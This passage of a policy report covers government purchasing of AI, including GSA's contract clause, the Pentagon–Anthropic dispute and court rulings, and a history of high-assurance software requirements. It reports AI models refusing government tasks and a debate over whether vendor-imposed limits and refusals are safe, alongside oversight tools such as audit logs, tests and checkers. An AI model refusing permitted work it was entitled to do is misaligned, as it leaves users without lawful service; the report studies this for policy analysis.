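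| Seller's liability for removing the system | Reasonable costs after a termination over neutrality | Capped | At most 25 percent of the order |

The final scope excludes a contractor's internal office tools and products in which the language model is incidental (Mondaq, 2026). A truck planner built around a language model and bought through GSA would fall under the clause, and so would a chatbot that answers questions about shelters. A routing program that uses no language model would not, even if it sent trucks over weak bridges.

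The seller must provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". According to MeriTalk, a system that works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents or calling other software, must make a summary of its recorded steps available to the government. Officials should be able to read the summary on screen and retrieve it through an audit log. The clause specifies that the summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

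An inspector could see that the truck planner had looked up the road map at 5 a.m., compared 40 routes and chosen one. This would help after an accident, because it might show that the planner had used last week's map, but it wouldn't prove in advance that no plan overloads a bridge.

The final clause requires a seller to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of learning that it has materially violated the clause. The seller must also report a security incident within 72 hours of discovery if the incident may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, and then send daily updates until it resolves the problem. Neither duty clearly covers a harmful decision by a system that is working as designed. If the planner sent a loaded truck onto a bridge that collapsed, no data would have leaked and the seller might not have broken any term. The 2024 memo's reporting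 requirement covered serious malfunctions, so it fitted such a case better.

Sellers must also report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its outputs less truthful. If an agency relies on tests, the planner could write plans with weaker guardrails for seven days before the agency heard about the change. With a proven checker in place, each of those plans would still have to pass its check.

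The right to test is GSA's strongest tool for safety. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the final wording, which lets the government run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. In the March draft, the seller also had to supply the tools for these tests, and the government could keep its test data and methods secret. Secrecy stops a seller from tuning its model to the test but also makes a poor result hard to dispute.

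The relief agency could use this right to run the planner on 3,000 simulated mornings and count the overloaded trucks. If it found none, it could claim with 95 percent confidence that the planner fails on fewer than one in 1,000 mornings like the simulated ones. But the clause sets no score that a system must reach, and it doesn't require the government to run such tests, so a busy agency may never run one.

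The government can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the seller had dealt with the performance problem. An agency that doubts its planner can therefore stop using it without first proving a breach, which helps when the evidence is a near miss. The financial threat to the seller is modest. If the government terminates a $500,000 order for cause, the seller's liability for the cost of taking the system out of service is capped at 25 percent, or $125,000. The cap covers only those removal costs, so the amount does not depend on the damage a bad plan could do.

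### A ban on refusals

The most disputed term in the March draft concerned what a model may decline to do. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a task because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". GSA added that sellers wouldn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Read literally, the term would have required a seller to switch off external filters and waive its usage policy, but any refusals the developer had trained into the model could stay.

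Civil-liberties groups objected that such terms would make AI less safe. Developers write usage policies partly to keep their systems from being used for tasks they do badly. The draft would have removed that protection without requiring the government to replace it with its own check. The objection is strong for uses where a mistake could kill someone or expose a person's private life, because outsiders may never learn of the mistake.

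The government's reason was that elected officials and the law should decide what an agency may do, and that an agency can't rely on a tool whose maker may forbid a lawful task. In 2025, for example, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A health agency may well need answers that a company would sensibly withhold from an anonymous member of the public.

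These positions are easier to reconcile when a system comes with a safety specification. The checker routinely rejects plans, which the agency wants because it wrote the rules about bridges and shelters. A conflict can arise when the seller adds a rule, for instance that no driver may work more than ten hours, and the agency has a lawful emergency reason to exceed that limit. A tender can avoid this by listing every rule that may block a plan and who may change it.

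GSA's June draft gave sellers written notice and a chance to fix problems before a termination for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026), but it kept the rule that GSA's clause overrides the seller's own commercial terms. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, had called that rule incompatible with a system meant for buying commercial products on commercial terms. A seller asked to supply a proof would probably make the same complaint. GSA's decision to keep the rule suggests that it can impose unusual terms on commercial AI when it cares enough about them.

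### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon pressed much harder than GSA did on refusals. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

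In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and mass surveillance.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Engineers can measure reliability, so the dispute over weapons might have become a question about evidence if the two sides had agreed on a maximum error rate and a test, though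 no test could have settled whether the law on surveillance is adequate.

The Pentagon thought Anthropic was claiming a veto over military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply goods and services needed for national defence. Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon was asking for.

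The Pentagon's position can be defended without assuming bad motives at Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a critical system will work when commanders need it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said more bluntly on television in November that a product is a risk to the supply chain if contractors who build weapons can't use it for weapons.

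President Trump announced on 27 February that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he issued two formal designations under different statutes, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. One rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which is specific to the Pentagon, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers federal purchasing generally. The Pentagon then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

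### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon-specific designation and the wider bans in March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the designation fell outside § 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary.

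Lin relied heavily on how little evidence the government had. Its entire rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, but later backed away from this claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat.

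She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, so the judgment does not limit its ordinary buying power. If the Pentagon had simply declined to renew Anthropic's agreement and bought from a competitor that accepted "all lawful uses", Anthropic would have had much less to challenge in court.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the FASCSA designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during the war with Iran. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

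The result depended mainly on the word "manipulate". FASCSA defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating its design and operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority focused on what a supplier does to a product's function and didn't require a bad motive.

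The majority also had some factual support, since Claude had refused tasks for government users and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred its use in an operation overseas. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system might "fail to engage" as expected.

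Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the law with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind, not an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a national-security label.

Both courts could be right about the definitions because the statutes differ. They disagree more directly about why the government acted. Lin saw punishment for public criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a failed contract negotiation. The record supports parts of both accounts. The Pentagon already wanted the contract term before Anthropic's public statement of 26 February, but a ban on unrelated business with defence contractors went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to get that term.

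The courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not use technology to enforce its usage policy on the government version, or see how the Pentagon used it. The D.C. Circuit looked at Anthropic's power when it trains the model and prepares updates. A buyer can reduce the risk from updates by testing each one before installing it and keeping the old version running until the new one passes. The Pentagon would still depend on Anthropic for improvements.

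In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises the ruling as too broad, asking whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk. The firm advises contractors, who have an interest in a narrow reading, but its example is a fair test of a definition that ignores motive.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Anthropic's supporters have included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which filed jointly in March, and former CIA director Leon Panetta. On 18 November, the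 government urged the court to refuse the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending later that month.

The exclusion has been incomplete. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, and in the summer the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model. The ban did not ruin Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, but few sellers of verified software could afford such a fight. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as insisting on 20 November that the company was still "definitely" a risk.

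### What the ruling means for a seller of restrained AI

The D.C. Circuit's reading could also affect companies that sell mildly optimizing planners. If training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, then building in restraint might count too. The government would still need to find a national security risk, so a company selling truck planners faces little risk, but one selling planners to the Pentagon would have to consider the possibility.

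A seller that limits its AI system is best protected when the buyer asks for the limit. An agency that wrote "the system shall choose only among ten ordinary plans" into its tender would have trouble claiming later that the seller had corrupted the product. A seller that chose the limit itself and disclosed it in a usage policy would be in roughly Anthropic's position.

Guaranteed-safe AI raises the same issue when a checker blocks an action. If a weapon does not fire because its checker detected a civilian vehicle, a commander may think it is broken even though it is following its specification. The specification therefore has to state in advance who can override the checker, under what conditions, and what record the override leaves. Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged draft contract language for months without agreeing on a much simpler version of that question.

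### DeepSeek

In October 2026 the government used FASCSA against a more obvious target, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company known for free, openly published models. The Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence ordered the exclusion and removal of its products. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and intelligence orders give no reasons. Homeland Security's civilian order, published on 20 October, cites known technical vulnerabilities, the company's obligation to give the Chinese government certain access, and the possibility that collected data could become "actionable intelligence".

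The civilian order is also the broadest, because it covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's technology. A contractor has to make reasonable inquiries into its supply chain, and a small software firm may not know which open model a subcontractor started from. The stated reasons fit the kind of foreign threat that Judge Henderson thought Congress had in mind, but they don't include a measured rate of harmful outputs. A model that replaces DeepSeek may be more secure against Chinese access, but the order gives an agency no information about how reliably the new model does tasks such as planning truck routes.

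### State purchasing

States buy AI under their own laws and can set different requirements. In California, the largest state, a 2023 order from Governor Gavin Newsom led to guidelines for buying generative AI. In March 2026 he ordered state purchasing officials to recommend new certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also directs state officials to review federal supply-chain-risk designations themselves, so that California can keep buying from a company if it considers the designation unjustified. The certifications would be self-attestations, which sellers make without a prior outside check. They would cover more of the harms that worry civil-liberties groups than the federal memos do, but would provide no better proof of a vendor's claims.

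### Who writes the terms, and for how long

The Pentagon's buying power led Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, to give up most of its usage limits, though it refused to give up the last two. GSA also yielded to sellers, narrowing its clause and dropping its ban on foreign AI after they complained. A government that wanted proofs could expect similar bargaining, with vendors asking to replace "proof" with "reasonable efforts" in the tender.

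The officials in charge have decided what federal AI buying power is used for. In 2024 they wanted testing and reports of serious malfunctions. By 2026 they wanted neutrality, data protection and, at the Pentagon, the removal of limits a developer had set. Both administrations used the same purchasing statutes, and another could use them to require a machine-checked proof for every AI system that routes trucks or controls a dam.

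That flexibility is a problem for anyone who has to invest before selling. OMB replaced M-24-18 about six months after releasing it. M-26-04 will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and GSA can rescind its clause at any time until it completes a formal rule. Even after that, a later administration could start another rulemaking. A company that hires proof engineers because of a White House memo might still be training them when the memo is replaced or expires.

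A signed contract offers more protection, because its terms still apply after the memo behind them expires. But federal agencies can normally end a contract for their own convenience, paying for the work done so far and a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit the seller expected from later years. A company that had spread the cost of a $700,000 proof over a five-year contract could have to argue in the first year about how much of that cost the government should repay.

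## What happened when governments demanded high-assurance software?

In the 1980s, U.S. defence officials asked computer makers for operating systems with formally proven security. Several companies spent years building them, but agencies bought very few. Officials had more success with a modest requirement that most major operating systems came to meet. When the government did obtain formal proofs, it had usually paid for the development itself.

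### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s the U.S. armed forces began to share computers among many users at once, some of whom had no security clearance. They wanted "multilevel" systems that could hold secret and unclassified files on one machine and show each user only the files they were cleared to see. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) describes the main difficulty, which is that hidden code in a program run by a cleared officer can copy a secret file into an unclassified one. The remedy is a rule, which no user can switch off, that a program may read files at or below its own level but may never write to a file at a lower level.

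Enforcing the rule was difficult. A program handling secret data can signal to an unclassified one without writing to its files, for example by filling and emptying the disk, because the other program can detect the change in free space. Specialists call this a covert channel. A buyer could see that a system had the rule, but not whether the system leaked information.

According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), an Air Force panel assumed in 1972 that the government would fund research, write specifications and then ask suppliers to build secure computers. The panel said almost nothing about the commercial computer industry, which designed its products for a much larger market. By the late 1970s the Pentagon had decided instead to publish criteria and grade the products that companies already sold.

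Those criteria, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, became known as the Orange Book for the colour of their cover. A new computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) published them in August 1983. The Department of Defense adopted a slightly revised version as a standard in December 1985, and a directive required its use throughout the department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books*.

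The table shows how many evaluations products completed in each of the seven classes from 1984 to 1998, based on Lipner's figures. Some products were evaluated more than once.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product met no higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can protect their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
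| B1 | Classification labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy and a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A small core that checks every access and is simple enough to analyse | 5 |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with formal evidence about the design | 4 |

For A1, a developer had to supply five things:

1. a formal model of the security policy, with a proof that the model is consistent
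2. a formal specification of the system's design
3. a demonstration, using proof tools where possible, that the design obeys the model
4. an argument, which could be informal, that the code matches the design
5. a formal search for covert channels, with a justification for any that remained

A1 therefore required proof about a program's design but not its code. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, with proof down to the source code, but the final version contained only speculation about what might lie beyond A1. For the relief agency's checker, an A1-style proof would show that a checker that follows the written design never releases a plan that overloads a bridge. An engineer would then have to compare the code with the design by hand.

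Robert Boyer and J Moore, two specialists in automated proof, argued in 1985 that a verified design was not enough reason to trust a program. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended design verification. He argued that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that finding design flaws brings the quickest benefit. He added that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the vendor would be selling a version three or four releases newer.

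Boyer and Moore were right about what an A1 rating left unproven, but few developers could have proved more. On one early project, specialists each verified two to six lines of code per working day, and probably fewer than 200 people could do such work. At that rate, verifying the 10,000-line kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to reach A1, would have taken about 7 to 20 person-years.

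### Few buyers at the top

The Orange Book's developers really wanted systems in classes B2 to A1. They called B1 "training wheels" and expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then build systems in the higher classes. But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and SCOMP, had completed evaluation at B2 or above.

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even on them. When it redesigned the product for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3. The company stopped its formal work and aimed for B3. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, but stopped marketing it and gave it to a security consultancy.

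Agencies were partly to blame because they did not enforce their own requirements. One participant recalled tenders that implied strong security, but officials then waived or weakened the requirement. Smith notes that the vast majority of companies selling multilevel systems aimed for a B1 rating, although Pentagon guidance did not recommend B1 for that use.

Products with high assurance ratings cost more and had usually fallen behind their competitors during years of evaluation. Many buyers chose newer, less secure products instead, and the low sales kept the price of the secure ones high.

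### Digital's VAX security kernel

The best-documented casualty is a security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading computer maker, developed for its VAX machines. The kernel made one computer behave like several, each of which could run Digital's ordinary operating systems at its own classification level, so customers could keep their existing software.

Digital's engineers conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. Its designers believed it could earn an A1 rating, although they never finished the formal specification of its design and conceded that the proof work had fallen behind the programming.

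The developers also reported that the kernel ran fast enough for them to do much of its later development on it. Engineers may tolerate delays that customers would not, but slow software doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The hardware was a bigger handicap, because by 1989 the VAX models the kernel was meant to run on were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest ones.

Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 because the market was insufficient, according to Lipner, who managed the group responsible and made the decision. He later gave several reasons. U.S. export rules on B3 and A1 systems would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and prospective users complained. The kernel was also designed for a large machine that many people shared, while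 customers were moving to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost.

Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users, but the product never went on sale, so nobody can know whether they were right. A firm government order for several hundred systems would have removed the worry about finding customers and made the export rules matter less. It would not have made a shared computer attractive to offices that used workstations, and the government would also have had to pay for the missing features. Through the export rules, one government department was restricting the sale of products that another wanted companies to build.

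### C2 by '92

Because so few highly rated products were available, the NSA's centre adopted a lower target in the late 1980s, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Vendors responded somewhat late, completing 30 evaluations across all classes by the end of 1992 and another 28 in 1994 and 1995.

The requirement was easy to enforce because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated. Lipner observes that agencies then found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not passed. Private customers got the same software, and the features C2 required are ordinary today. He leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway and whether the NSA's particular interpretation was worth its cost.

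Vendors and evaluators argued for years over how to interpret the criteria. In 1984 IBM's RACF, a security add-on for its large computers, received a C1 rating, although an earlier draft of the criteria had named it as a likely C2 product. By contemporary accounts, IBM thought that clearing old data from reused storage, as C2 required, would slow the system too much. Vendors and evaluators also discussed the criteria in a shared online forum, where most entries were technical but some from the mid- and late 1980s were adversarial. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Vendors also hired people to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

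A rating could also be a poor guide to a product's security in normal use. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with a disabled floppy drive and no network connection.

Few private buyers wanted the features that distinguished class B. Companies had no system of clearances, and banks worried more about people altering data than reading it. The military had difficulties too. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, a system that followed the rule against writing to lower levels was almost unusable for military email. Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's main contributors, points out in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the book's classes were explicitly meant for stand-alone computers.

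### The Common Criteria

By the early 1990s several European countries had their own security criteria, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations. At the end of the decade the international Common Criteria replaced the American and European criteria. The Common Criteria separate what a product does from the strength of the evidence for it. A protection profile lists the security functions expected of a type of product, such as a firewall. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, set the evidence required, from basic testing up to a formally verified design.

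This separation corrected a flaw in the Orange Book that would have mattered to the relief agency. The Orange Book required systems with strong evidence to also have a long list of security functions, so it had no suitable class for a simple program with a strong proof, such as the agency's checker would be. Systems that aimed for A1 had to be fairly large, which made them harder to verify. But the old scale was easier to use. A programme manager who did not understand what went into B2 could still find out where to use a B2 system, and one veteran of the Orange Book warned that buyers would get hurt if they could pick and choose.

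The U.S. government then made evaluation compulsory for some of the products it bought. In January 2000 a committee responsible for the security of national-security systems issued a policy called NSTISSP No. 11. From July 2002, agencies could buy commercial security products for those systems only if an approved scheme had evaluated them.

The policy named no minimum level, and few vendors went beyond EAL4, which involves a review of design documents but no proof. Countries also recognised each other's certificates only up to EAL4. Microsoft obtained that level for Windows 2000 in October 2002, against a profile written for well-managed organisations whose users were not hostile. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 computers over the internet. The evaluation had not covered determined attackers, so the worm did not make the certificate false.

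The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the scheme, in which accredited laboratories evaluate products independently of their makers. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) found benefits in this for national-security systems, but found that NIAP had no metrics or evidence to show that evaluation made products more secure. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reported that evaluation took so long that agencies often found the product they needed missing from the approved list, or listed only in an older version. A Cisco executive said that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved and that evaluation should take no more than six months. AI developers often replace their models faster than that.

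GAO considered whether to extend the requirement to other federal systems and thought that doing so could further strain the scheme's resources. Both the benefits and the problems would probably have carried over to those systems.

Lipner writes that as independent researchers published more flaws in commercial software, it became evident that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. The countries in the scheme concluded that its more detailed evaluations, with all their design documents, brought no benefit. They turned to profiles that narrowly specify a product's security features and the tests to check them. In 2014 NIAP said that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost.

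By then Lipner had spent years leading Microsoft's own process for writing secure software, so he had a professional interest in the alternative to government evaluation, but his account fits GAO's earlier finding that nobody could show a benefit. The lighter profiles at least cost less and give results that another laboratory can repeat. But they resemble a level 2 verifier on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, which is a standard set of tests.

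None of this is evidence against formal proof. Most of the evaluated products that attackers broke into had passed based on design documents and tests. The few A1 systems served a small defence market, and nobody has compared how well they and ordinary products withstood attacks.

### The Ada mandate

The Pentagon also tried to improve software by choosing the programming language. In the 1970s its contractors were writing weapons software in hundreds of languages and dialects, many of which only a few people could maintain. The department sponsored a competition to design a single replacement, Ada, which became a standard in 1983. Ada's strict rules let a compiler reject many mistakes before the software runs.

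In 1983 the Defense Department ordered new mission-critical programmes to use the programming language Ada from the following year, and in 1987 it broadened the policy. Congress put the rule into law in 1990. After 1 June 1991, all Defense Department software had to be written in Ada "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption.

Those two qualifications gave programme managers plenty of room to avoid Ada. They could obtain waivers or argue that another language was cheaper, and some used other languages without asking. The mandate still created a market for Ada compilers. Many companies built them, and the government tested them for conformity with the standard. But a compiler could pass the tests and still be slow or awkward to use, as early ones often were.

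Commercial programmers mostly chose C and later C++, which had more tools and more trained programmers. Contractors found it harder to hire Ada programmers, which gave them another reason to ask for a waiver. Ada did gain users in aviation and railway signalling, where software errors can kill people.

*Ada and Beyond*, a 1997 report by a National Research Council committee, recommended that the Pentagon keep the Ada requirement for custom warfighting software, where no commercial market existed, and drop it elsewhere. The committee also wanted officials to consider the choice of language as part of a wider engineering review and to keep paying for Ada tools. In April 1997 Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge of the department's computing policy, ended the mandate altogether.

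Ada suited much of what the Pentagon needed, but a contractor could follow the mandate to use it and still deliver a badly designed program. Engineers later built tools that can prove properties of code written in SPARK, a subset of Ada, but the mandate never required such proofs.

### Weak demand or a weak standard

Sellers had too little reason to build A1 products, because agencies waived the requirement and export rules shut out foreign buyers. Stricter enforcement would have brought more sellers into the market, but by 1990 A1 was a poor match for what people needed. If every agency had insisted on it, office staff might have ended up with secure computers they could hardly use for email.

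The C2 and NSTISSP No. 11 requirements created the demand that A1 lacked, because agencies had to buy evaluated products. The major vendors supplied products that met the government's specifications. But a C2 rating or an EAL4 certificate showed only that a product had certain features and documents, not that it would withstand a skilled attacker.

Weak enforcement was the smaller problem with the Ada mandate. Even a mandate without waivers would have been limited by the Pentagon's small share of the world's software purchases, because compiler makers and programmers followed the larger market. Lipner draws the same conclusion about security, that the government was not a big enough customer to fundamentally change how vendors built their products.

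None of these programmes both enforced its requirement and demanded proof about the code itself, so the record doesn't show whether doing both would have worked. It does suggest that, before asking for verified AI, an agency should secure a commitment to buy the product even if a cheaper one appears, and make sure that the property the seller proves is one that users need. The second condition is easier to meet for the truck checker, because the bridge limits will still matter when the planning software is out of date.

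### Proofs from government contracts

Formal methods fared better when an agency paid for the development and had a use for the result. In 1987 the NSA's computer security centre hired Honeywell to build LOCK, an operating system meant to meet or exceed A1. The team later became a separate company, Secure Computing. Smith worked there when he analysed the project's costs, and he had detailed records because government contracts required them.

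| LOCK software work, 1987–1992 | Hours |
|---|---|
| Security-critical software | 64,448 |
| Formal specifications and proofs for it | 37,581 |
| Assurance for the encryption software | 6,582 |
| Everything else | 102,780 |
| Total | 211,391 |

The formal work added 58 percent to the cost of the security-critical software. Together with the checks on the encryption software, it added about 26 percent to the project's total hours. This is a much smaller share than seL4's proof required, because the LOCK team did not formally prove its code. The 37,581 hours are roughly 20 person-years, about as much effort as seL4's first proof took, but they covered the design of nearly 116,000 lines, while seL4's proof covered 8,700 lines of actual code.

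LOCK also ran at about 97 percent of the speed of an ordinary Unix system on similar hardware, against a target of 80 percent. The comparison somewhat favors LOCK, because only LOCK had a second processor to make its security decisions.

The formal work uncovered 68 percent of the security flaws that the team found in LOCK's critical mechanisms. When the team turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, a product that passes email between military networks at different classification levels, only 14 percent of the flaws detected were of a kind that formal methods could catch, but the formal team found 19 percent of all the flaws. This may be because people who write specifications read a design very closely. Smith concludes that the value of formal assurance depends on how many of a system's essential properties the formal model covers.

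LOCK cost about $23 million and the Mail Guard another $9 million. Military and government sites used the Guard, and LOCK's security architecture became the basis of Sidewinder, a commercial firewall. NSA researchers and their partners developed one of LOCK's mechanisms, which restricts each program to listed kinds of data, into part of SELinux, a security system for Linux. Android phones now use SELinux, so private users have the mechanism, but without the evidence required for an A1 rating.

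Blacker, a set of devices that protected the Defense Data Network, earned an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Its developer had learned from earlier projects in which mathematicians and programmers worked separately. The programmers drifted away from the design, and the mathematicians ended up writing the specification from the finished code. So on Blacker, the programmers took classes in formal notation and the mathematicians reviewed the code. The team still rewrote and proved its specifications about three times on average before finding the right level of detail.

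By 2012 the tools had improved enough for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, to aim for proofs about working code. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) paid for formally verified software for vehicles and hired a team of professional attackers to test it. The attackers first took control of an ordinary small quadcopter. After engineers rebuilt its software, the attackers spent six weeks trying to break in again, with access to the source code, and failed.

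HACMS then moved to Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put the seL4 kernel underneath the onboard software, without verifying all of that software, and used it to separate the flight controls from less trusted parts. In one test the attackers started with control of the software that ran the camera. They could crash that part of the system but could not reach the flight controls, even during a flight with safety pilots on board. The relief agency's checker would contain its planner in a similar way.

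DARPA paid for the proof tools, the rebuilt software and the attackers who tested it, but the programme did not require the Army or any other service to buy a helicopter built this way.

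## Why do buyers pay for certified avionics?

Airlines pay for certified avionics, the electronics that help pilots fly and navigate, because the law forbids them to fly without evidence that the software works. Avionics makers spend years collecting that evidence, and airlines pay for it in the price of the aircraft. Airlines have bought high-assurance software for decades, and suppliers compete to sell it to them. Because the law requires the evidence, aviation is a good precedent for regulating AI but a much weaker one for changing it through contracts.

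### From a risk target to a software level

Regulators limit how often a failure may happen based on what it would do to the aircraft. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the method for transport aircraft in its circular *AC 25.1309-1B*, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly the same failure classes. Engineers then give the software a level from A to E under DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011.

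| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Possible injuries, much heavier work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Inconvenience, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | D | 26 |
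| No safety effect | None | None | E | 0 |

The limit for catastrophic failures comes from rough reasoning about past accidents. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate of system-caused accidents equally among them, which allows each condition to occur once per billion flight hours. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training firm that restates the European guidance, describes this figure as an approximate value for the term "extremely improbable". Designers must also make sure that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

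Numerical limits suit parts that wear out at measurable rates. Software fails because of mistakes in it, and testing can't show that such mistakes are rare enough. To claim fewer than one failure in a billion hours with 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft in constant flight. Regulators therefore require a stricter development process when a failure would have worse consequences, rather than a failure probability for the software itself. A Level A rating doesn't establish that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so it falls short of the quantitative guarantee that defines guaranteed-safe AI.

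### What Level A demands

Someone other than the developer must check 30 of Level A's 71 objectives. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. They test the software with normal and abnormal inputs, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. At Level C the tests must run every statement, and at Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false.

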